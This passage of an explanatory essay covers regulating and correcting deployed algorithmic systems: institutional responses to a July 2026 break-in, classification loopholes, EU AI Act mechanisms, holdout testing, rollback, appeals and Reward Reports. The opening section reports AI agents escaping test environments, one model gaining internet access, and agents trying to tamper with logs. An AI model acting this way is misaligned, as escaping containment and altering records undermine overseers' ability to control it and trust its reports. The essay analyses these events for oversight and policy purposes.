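| Date in 2026 | Response | Link to the July break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and a rewrite of its safety rules | Likely from the timing and subject, which alone do not prove it |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | Indirect at most; the stated trigger was a research model that had gained limited internet access |
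| By mid-October | European Commission reportedly asks OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test models | Likely, since both companies had disclosed escapes from test environments |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Direct; the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards |

Axios reported the August announcement, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the September pause. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported the Commission's questions, and the *Los Angeles Times* reported the lawsuit. In early December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of both companies, perhaps within the month.

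OpenAI's new rules bar live internet access during frontier training and require a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. Developers must also make a safety case, an argument from evidence that a model is safe enough. The July Hugging Face break-in probably influenced these rules, since OpenAI called it a "warning shot". But the internet ban fits the September event at least as well, so the break-in should not get credit for all of them.

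OpenAI now also has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Independent investigators took about six weeks to publish an explanation of the break-in, and California took 18 weeks to sue. The fast stop is valuable, but it helps only after someone has noticed a problem and decided to order a halt.

The feedback loop is not yet complete. No court has ruled on California's allegations, and the Commission has made no finding. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research and testing before release. The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear how that limit applies to agents that escape from a closed test. There is also no evidence yet that OpenAI's rules have changed how its agents behave. A fall in recorded break-ins could result from better behaviour, stronger containment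 or better concealment, and Greenblatt reports that the July agents tried to tamper with logs.

### When a human reviewer lowers the classification

Developers and agencies respond to rules as well as incidents, and sometimes the easiest response is to change how they describe a system. A 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget sets requirements for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, defined as AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must apply safeguards such as impact assessments, staff training and a chance to appeal, and must stop using a high-impact system if they cannot properly reduce its risks.

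OMB presumes that certain uses of AI are high-impact. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, from OPM, the government's personnel office, explains that an agency can depart from this presumption if an official states in writing that a use does not meet the definition of high-impact. The news site FedScoop found that the Department of Homeland Security appeared to do this often in its January 2026 list of AI systems.

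In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) criticizes DHS for relying on the presence of a human reviewer. One example is a border tower that detects people and vehicles and alerts agents. DHS says the system is not high-impact because it "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect". Froude replies that officials cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed agents go. This argument is convincing for the decision to send agents, even if a person makes every later decision. Relying on the alerts also creates selective labels, because agents learn little about places where the tower sends no alert.

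Her wider claim that DHS has avoided the high-impact label for its immigration enforcement tools seems too broad. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that the department gave that label to 35 law-enforcement uses for 2025. But FedScoop found that Customs and Border Protection, in an updated list, had removed the label from a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and had erased the risk-management answers it had already filled in.

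The agencies in these cases changed a classification rather than redesigning a system to avoid one. Just Security reports that DHS made the same argument about human review under earlier rules, so the practice predates the current memorandum. Still, a test based on "a principal basis" gives agencies a reason to keep a person at the end of the process, even if that person wouldn't notice a wrong recommendation. Exempted uses then skip the assessments and appeals that might have shown the exemption was a mistake.

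Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended purpose would determine its class, and a provider could not lower the class simply by adding a human reviewer. For example, if a benefits office used a model to recommend refusals and required a caseworker to confirm them, an American agency could argue that the caseworker's judgement was the principal basis for each refusal. Under the EU draft, the system would be high-risk because it evaluates individual claims.

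The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, such as sorting documents into fixed folders. Under the draft, software that ranks documents by usefulness or recommends a decision doesn't qualify for this exemption. The draft also treats linked components as one system, so a provider can't avoid the rules by splitting a model into harmless-looking parts. Under Article 6 of the Act, a system that profiles people is always high-risk if it falls within a listed use. Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, but they must document the decision and register the system.

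Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an organisation could formally comply even if its reviewers approve nearly everything.

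### Adaptive rules and fixed rules

Adaptive regulation means rules that lawmakers design to change as evidence comes in. One reason to use it is to limit drift. A rule that nobody revises has a k of zero, so its errors accumulate as technology changes. Similarly, agents under the evolved constitution had to keep contributing to a shared pool after this had become wasteful. Revision can also remove requirements that turn out to do no good.

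The AI Act provides some ways to update its rules as evidence emerges. Under Article 6, the Commission may add or modify exemptions if "concrete and reliable evidence" shows that certain systems pose no significant risk, and must delete an exemption if such evidence shows that doing so is necessary to maintain protection. Article 57 provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test systems under an authority's supervision. Each country must have access to one by 2 August 2027, and the authorities must report each year on what they have learned, including any need to revise the Act.

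Both mechanisms depend on evidence, and the law affects which evidence gets collected. Providers have to collect monitoring data on high-risk systems but not on exempt ones, so evidence against an exemption will be scarce even if the exemption is a mistake. In sandboxes, regulators learn from companies that choose to take part, and those may be more careful than the rest. The Commission could reduce the problem by examining a random sample of registered exempt systems, since national authorities can already ask to see the provider's assessment.

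Fixed rules give companies time to prepare and let people who lose a benefit or a loan find out what the rule was. They also prevent the overcorrection in the benefits example and give lobbyists fewer chances to push for changes. The Digital Omnibus illustrates the drawback of changing the rules. It moved the deadline from August 2026 to December 2027, so a company that had prepared for the first date spent money earlier than it needed to, while one that had waited got more time. Both now have some reason to wait again.

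The evidence behind that postponement was also one-sided. Companies could describe the cost of preparing for the rules, but nobody could measure whether the rules reduced harm, because the main requirements had not yet applied. The EU may still have been right to delay them, since missing standards are a real obstacle.

How often a rule should change depends on the part. Duties to keep records and report incidents should rarely change, because each change makes it harder to compare one year with the next, as happened with Meta's figures on harmful content. A right to appeal should also stay fixed, since someone who has lost a benefit cannot wait for the next review. Thresholds and technical tests can change more often, in small steps if the evidence is old. The FDA's plans work roughly this way, with the model changing under an agreed procedure.

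The power to adapt must also work in both directions to correct an overshoot. Under Article 6, changes to the exemptions must not decrease the Act's overall level of protection, so the Commission can tighten an exemption that proves too generous but cannot use this power to loosen rules that prove too strict overall. Loosening them takes new legislation, and the Omnibus took almost eight months from proposal to signature even with a deadline approaching.

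## How to keep a system measurable and correctable

A regulator that wants to correct a system without overshooting needs recent figures that the system has not distorted. The organisation running the system needs the same figures, as well as ways to keep an error small while staff look for the cause, to stop the system, and to repair any damage it has done. All of this has to be in place early because, as Fybish and Susnjak note, the effects of a feedback loop may show only after long use, and by then it is too late to collect the missing records.

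### Random checks

The simplest way to reveal an error is to select some cases at random. A lender can approve a few hundred randomly chosen applicants regardless of what the model predicts for them, and a benefits office can review a random sample of claims. Reweighting old records can't replace this when some applicants had no chance of approval, because the records contain no repayment outcomes for them.

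Random checks cost the lender money through defaults. At the office, they take staff time and inconvenience honest claimants. Small samples also miss rare errors. If 300 random checks find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1 per cent, which is 1,000 people in a programme of 100,000. Reviewers find only the errors they can recognise.

Simulation can help an organisation decide what to monitor, although it cannot reveal a feedback loop that nobody thought to include. *FairSense* (2025) models a lending loop in which a refused applicant applies elsewhere, and the extra credit inquiries lower that person's score. The lender controls its own cut-off but not how credit bureaus update scores. According to *Long-Term Risks in ML Systems*, a summary of the same research, the software generates many possible futures and finds the few parameters that affect them most, so that developers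 can monitor those closely.

### Withheld predictions

Suppose a hospital's model correctly forecasts a 20 per cent risk of a complication for a group of patients. Doctors treat all of them, and the treatment halves the risk. Only 10 per cent have the complication, so the model seems to overestimate the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital retrains on these records, the new forecast will be 10 per cent. Doctors may then stop treating the group, and the risk will return to 20 per cent.

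Now suppose the hospital withholds the scores of 500 such patients, chosen at random, and their doctors do not give the treatment without a score. If the model is right, about 100 of them will have the complication, with a standard error of

√(500 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 9.

A true risk of 10 per cent would produce only about 50 cases, so a count near 100 is strong evidence that the model is calibrated for this group. But the sample is too small to detect a modest error, since a true risk of 18 per cent would produce about 90 cases.

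About 50 of the 100 patients with complications would have avoided them if their doctors had seen the scores. Withholding scores from only 100 patients would reduce the number of avoidable complications to about ten, but the estimated risk could then easily be from 12 to 28 per cent.

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea into a method for retraining. Shortly before each update, the hospital randomly selects patients to receive ordinary care without a score, then fits the next model only to their records. The hospital can't use patients who were scored but not treated instead, because doctors chose whom to leave untreated.

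Their main example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. A score helps doctors decide who should take aspirin to prevent it. For a region with 400,000 pregnancies between updates, they estimate that the best number to hold out is 10,271, with a 90 per cent interval from 8,103 to 12,438. The region would then expect 8,172 cases over five years. A second estimation method suggested holding out 13,313 women and expected 8,164 cases, so the exact number matters little. By the rates in the paper, the 10,271 women would have roughly 15 to 35 more cases than if they had received scores. (Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues did not have the original patient data, so they used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with sample size.)

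The method suits large populations best because the ideal number of people to hold out grows only with the square root of the population, under a simple assumption about how models improve with more data. A region with 4,000 pregnancies would need to withhold scores from about 1,000 women, a quarter of the total, which few hospitals would accept.

Withholding predictions no longer gives an accurate measure of the model's performance if doctors have learned to recognise the patients it flags. Suppose they recognise half of the 500 patients as the kind it usually flags, and treat them even without seeing a score. About 75 patients will then have the complication instead of 100, and the model will again seem to overestimate the risk. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider this a minor problem if the change in doctors' habits lasts, because it then becomes part of ordinary care. They also suggest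 assigning some doctors only to patients without scores. That would help with deference to the model, but doctors who used it last year may still be influenced by it.

### The ethical objection and a causal alternative

Withholding a score is easiest to defend before anyone knows whether the score helps. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, object that once a tool becomes part of standard care, its absence may endanger patients or unfairly reduce their care. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that refusing to withhold scores can be less ethical than withholding them, because an inaccurate update affects everyone. They accept that the method is unsuitable where leaving even one patient without a score would be unacceptable.

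Both arguments have merit, and the choice between them should probably depend on how severe the outcome is. A hospital could justify withholding a score for tooth decay much more easily than one for septic shock. The patients who bear the risk are also not the ones who benefit from the next model, so the total number of cases is not enough to decide the question.

Ansari and colleagues propose estimating what would have happened without the model. In the example, suppose the model issues alerts for 1,000 patients, doctors treat all of them, and 100 have the complication. Before the model arrived, doctors treated none of these patients. If separate evidence shows that treatment lowers the risk by ten percentage points, the alerts prevented 100 complications. Adding these to the 100 observed cases gives 200 in 1,000, which matches the forecast of 20 per cent. Where doctors already treated some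 patients, the calculation compares the effect of treatment before and after deployment:

model's effect = (treatment effect × share treated after) − (treatment effect × share treated before).

The treatment effect here is the average among those treated in each period.

The correction can be large. Ansari and colleagues added simulated treatments to the records of a real hospital model. As the treatments became more common and effective, the model's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, far worse than guessing, although its forecasts had not changed. They then tested their correction on a million simulated patients. When the model raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, its apparent sensitivity (the share of complications it had flagged) was off by about 40 per cent, and the share of its alerts that seemed correct was off by about 65 per cent. The corrected figures stayed close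 to the true ones in all four scenarios.

These simulations did not test the method's main weakness, because the simulated doctors never acted on information missing from the records. Real doctors may treat a patient because of something unrecorded, such as how ill the patient looks, and this can distort the estimated effect of treatment. If treatment lowers the risk by five percentage points but the hospital believes it lowers it by ten, the method will give a risk of 20 per cent when the true figure is 15. The error is smaller where a model changes who gets treatment without changing how many do, as in a full intensive-care unit.

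The method also requires a yes-or-no outcome, one prediction per patient, and doctors who respond only to alerts. It is a promising alternative where withholding scores would be dangerous, but so far the evidence for it comes from simulation. A hospital could estimate the treatment effect in a randomised trial, then occasionally check the result against a small group without scores.

### Keeping an error small

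Once an organisation can measure an error, it can limit how fast the error grows. One way is to move the model only part of the distance that retraining recommends. If the loop's gain is g and the organisation moves a fraction s of the distance, each round multiplies the error by

1 − s(1 − g).

Smaller steps can stop overcorrection. The lender that phoned risky borrowers had a gain of −1.5, so its errors swung ever wider. Half-steps (s = 0.5) change the multiplier to −0.25, and the swings quickly fade. But smaller steps only slow a reinforcing loop whose gain is above 1. With a gain of 1.2, for example, half-steps lower the multiplier only to 1.1, so errors keep growing.

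Less frequent updates give people time to see the results. A borrower may take a year to default, so a lender that retrains every month will deploy 12 versions before it has a full year of results for the first. But waiting is harmful when the world is changing. In a simulation by Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, a model that was never updated gave steadily worse results, although retraining on treated patients was much worse. In their theory, when predictions are withheld from some people, updates should be more frequent in larger populations. The right interval therefore depends on the quality of the evidence as well as the speed of change.

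An organisation also needs test data that the model has not influenced. Records from before deployment allow a fair comparison of model versions, but they become less like current cases over time. Fresh random samples reflect current cases, but results from different years are harder to compare. Keeping both kinds of data solves most of the problem, as long as developers do not repeatedly choose models by their scores on the same test.

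Changing several things at once makes the cause of a new error hard to find. Suppose a lender introduces a new model and a stricter cut-off in the same month, and refusals rise from 200 to 260 per 1,000 applications. The lender can run the same applications through all four combinations of old or new model and old or new cut-off to see how each change affects refusals.

| | Old cut-off | New cut-off |
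|---|---|---|
| Old model | 200 refusals | 220 refusals |
| New model | 230 refusals | 260 refusals |

The model alone adds 30 refusals, the cut-off alone adds 20, and using both together adds another ten. If the lender had also redefined "default", it would need to test eight combinations and have the old loans relabelled.

This comparison explains the immediate change in decisions but not how borrowers will respond. To measure their response, the lender has to introduce the changes one at a time and wait for results after each, or introduce them in a different order at different branches. Testing three changes one at a time would take three years if each needs a year of results. A lender facing an urgent fault will therefore sometimes have to change everything at once and accept that it may never learn which change worked.

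### Equal results over the long run

Some researchers, including the control theorists Robert Shorten and Jakub Mareček, want to design the loop itself so that early errors fade. *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI*, their 2022 paper with Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues, distinguishes equal treatment, which concerns one trip round the loop, from equal impact, which concerns the average result over many trips.

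In one example, a lender offers up to $50,000 to anyone who has never defaulted. This treats everyone equally, but people on low incomes default more often on such large loans, and the lender refuses those who defaulted in later years. A limit of three times a person's salary treats people differently, but it may let those on low incomes repay, build a credit history and eventually do as well as everyone else.

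Let y_i(j) be the result for person i in round j. Equal impact requires the average

[y_i(0) + y_i(1) + … + y_i(k)] / (k + 1)

to approach the same value for everyone as k grows, regardless of where each person started. A weaker version compares only people who are alike in everything except protected characteristics such as race. The patrol urn with equal crime in both districts fails this test, because its final share depends on the first few draws.

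*humancompatible.interconnect* (Nazarov, Quinn and colleagues, 2025) provides open-source software to check whether the effect of a loop's starting point fades. The software compares copies of a system that begin in different states but experience the same random events. If each round multiplies the distance between any two copies by C or less on average, with C below 1, the starting point eventually stops mattering, though this may take a long time. If C is 0.9 and each round takes a year, 35 per cent of the original difference may remain after ten years.

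Integral control, a standard engineering method, can break this guarantee. It responds to the sum of past errors, which helps bring a total exactly to its target. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it can also make individual results depend on starting conditions. For example, a lender might meet its target of approving exactly half of its applicants every year but always approve the same people. *Predictability and Fairness in Social Sensing* (2020) warns that without the right stability conditions, some participants may monopolise the resources.

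Zhou and colleagues tested their approach with five groups of 1,000 simulated households, using American income figures by race from 2002 to 2020. Each year the lender retrained a simple scorecard and decided who would get a mortgage. The average default rates of Black, white and Asian households fell to a similar level.

That result is weaker than it sounds. The simulation drew household incomes from each year's figures for the relevant race, and defaulting did not reduce later income, so it did not model how one refusal or default can make a person poorer. Under its repayment formula, a household earning $50,000 almost never defaults. It also counted a default only when the lender had offered a mortgage, so default rates could be equal even if access to loans was very unequal.

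Neither paper reports using the method in a real lending system. Nazarov and colleagues acknowledge that C is difficult to estimate for large neural networks, where the available methods either do not scale or have no known limit on their error. For now, the work is mainly useful in practice for raising the question of whether a person who starts with a bad record can ever catch up.

### Stopping a system

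To be able to stop a system quickly, an organisation should decide in advance who may halt it and what evidence would justify doing so. People soon stop trusting a trigger that is too sensitive. If a healthy system has a 5 per cent chance of failing each monthly check by accident, it has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Lowering the chance per check to 0.5 per cent reduces the yearly chance to 6 per cent, but it also delays the response to small real errors.

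People also need a way to do the work without the model. A hospital that switches off its detection software depends on its doctors' unaided skill, so the doctors need regular practice without the software to keep that option open. A lender with no fallback may keep a faulty model running because refusing all applications seems worse.

### What rollback leaves behind

Rollback means replacing a faulty version with an earlier one. It requires dated copies of the model, the decision rule and the category definitions, because nobody has tested the old model with a new cut-off. Restoring the software, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, does not reverse the faulty version's effects on people or data.

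Suppose a lender's new model raises interest rates in a town, and 10 per cent of the town's 10,000 borrowers default instead of 5 per cent. The lender then restores the old model and the old rates, but the 500 people who defaulted because of the higher rates still have their debts and damaged credit records. If each now has a 30 per cent chance of defaulting next year instead of 5 per cent, the town will have about 125 more defaults than before the new model, and its default rate will be about 6.25 per cent. The old model was trained on data from when the rate was 5 per cent, so that data no longer matches the town.

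The lender's data also now include a year of defaults that its own prices caused. Unless someone marks them, the next retraining will use them as facts about the borrowers. Applicants whom the faulty model refused may not return. Even restoring the old settings can produce new behaviour, as in the chatbot example, where people had grown used to flattering answers.

Repair therefore means going back through past decisions. For each one, the lender needs the information it had at the time, the versions of the model, rule and definitions it used, the score, any override and the final action. It can then run the old applications through a corrected system and find the people whose results would have differed. Some remedies are fairly simple, such as refunding excess interest or inviting refused applicants to apply again. Correcting a default that other lenders have already used is much harder.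 The records are also sensitive and expensive to keep, and privacy rules may limit how long a lender can keep them.

### Appeals that fix one case

Appeals can reveal errors as well as undo them, but in some systems few people appeal. According to KFF, an American health-policy research organisation, patients and doctors appealed about 12 per cent of private Medicare Advantage insurers' denials of treatment requests in 2023. About 82 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. The figures cover decisions by people as well as software, so they do not measure any model's errors.

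Out of 100 denials, about 12 led to an appeal and ten to a full or partial reversal. These reversals don't show how many of the other 88 denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. An insurer could estimate that number by reviewing a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. If it trained a model on the final decisions without this review, it would be treating every unappealed denial as correct.

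A person can win an appeal without the system changing. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income across the year, although many had earned it unevenly. The royal commission into the scheme reported in 2023 that tribunal members had repeatedly rejected this method in individual cases. The government did not appeal against those rulings and kept using the method for other people until late 2019. In 2020 it promised to refund about A$720 million to some 373,000 people.

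Robodebt used a simple formula rather than machine learning, but the same thing could happen with any automated system. The refunds also show that large-scale repair is possible when records survive, though money cannot undo years of distress. An organisation could use appeals to correct the system by recording the reason for every reversal and searching for similar cases whenever a reason recurs. It would have to send those findings to someone with authority over the model or rule, since an appeals officer can usually change only the individual case.

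### A record of what the system is for

Tracing a changed objective requires a different kind of record, such as a *Reward Report*, which documents what a system optimises and why. "Reward" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to take actions that earn a high score. The white paper *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) introduced the reports as documents to write before deployment. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) turned them into documents that developers keep updating, and extended them to any model that an organisation repeatedly retrains.

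A report has six sections. The first identifies the system and who runs it, and the second explains the objective and known ways it could go wrong. The third covers the people and institutions involved, including how users can contest a decision. The last three describe the technical design, the tests and the maintenance plan. The maintenance plan sets a date for the next review, lists events that should prompt an earlier one, and logs what changed and why. A report could also let an affected group demand an audit.

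The second section should also list "oversight metrics", measures that matter but are not part of the reward. A report on the April 2025 GPT-4o update might have listed thumbs-up clicks as a new part of the reward and sycophancy as an oversight metric. That would have made the missing sycophancy test easier to notice, but it would not have forced OpenAI to run the test or act on the result.

Gilbert and colleagues wrote a sample report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and intended to improve through user feedback. They corresponded with its designers, and their questions included how often Meta would retrain the language model, which outputs would make the designers take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its operation. They also wrote reports on a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic-control project.

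These examples show that people can apply the template to real systems, but not that it improves decisions over time. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) presents Reward Reports as a way to keep assessing a system after deployment but does not measure their effect. According to the project's website, Reward Reports, many questions remain about where the method applies. The site names no company that has maintained a report through successive versions of its own system.

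In Hugging Face's *Brief introduction to RL documentation*, Lambert writes that private companies run some of the most influential systems largely without regulation, so the public is left to document them. Volunteers can record visible changes in behaviour but usually cannot see the reward weights or the reasons for changing them. A company's staff can see both but may prefer not to record that a popular update made the product worse.
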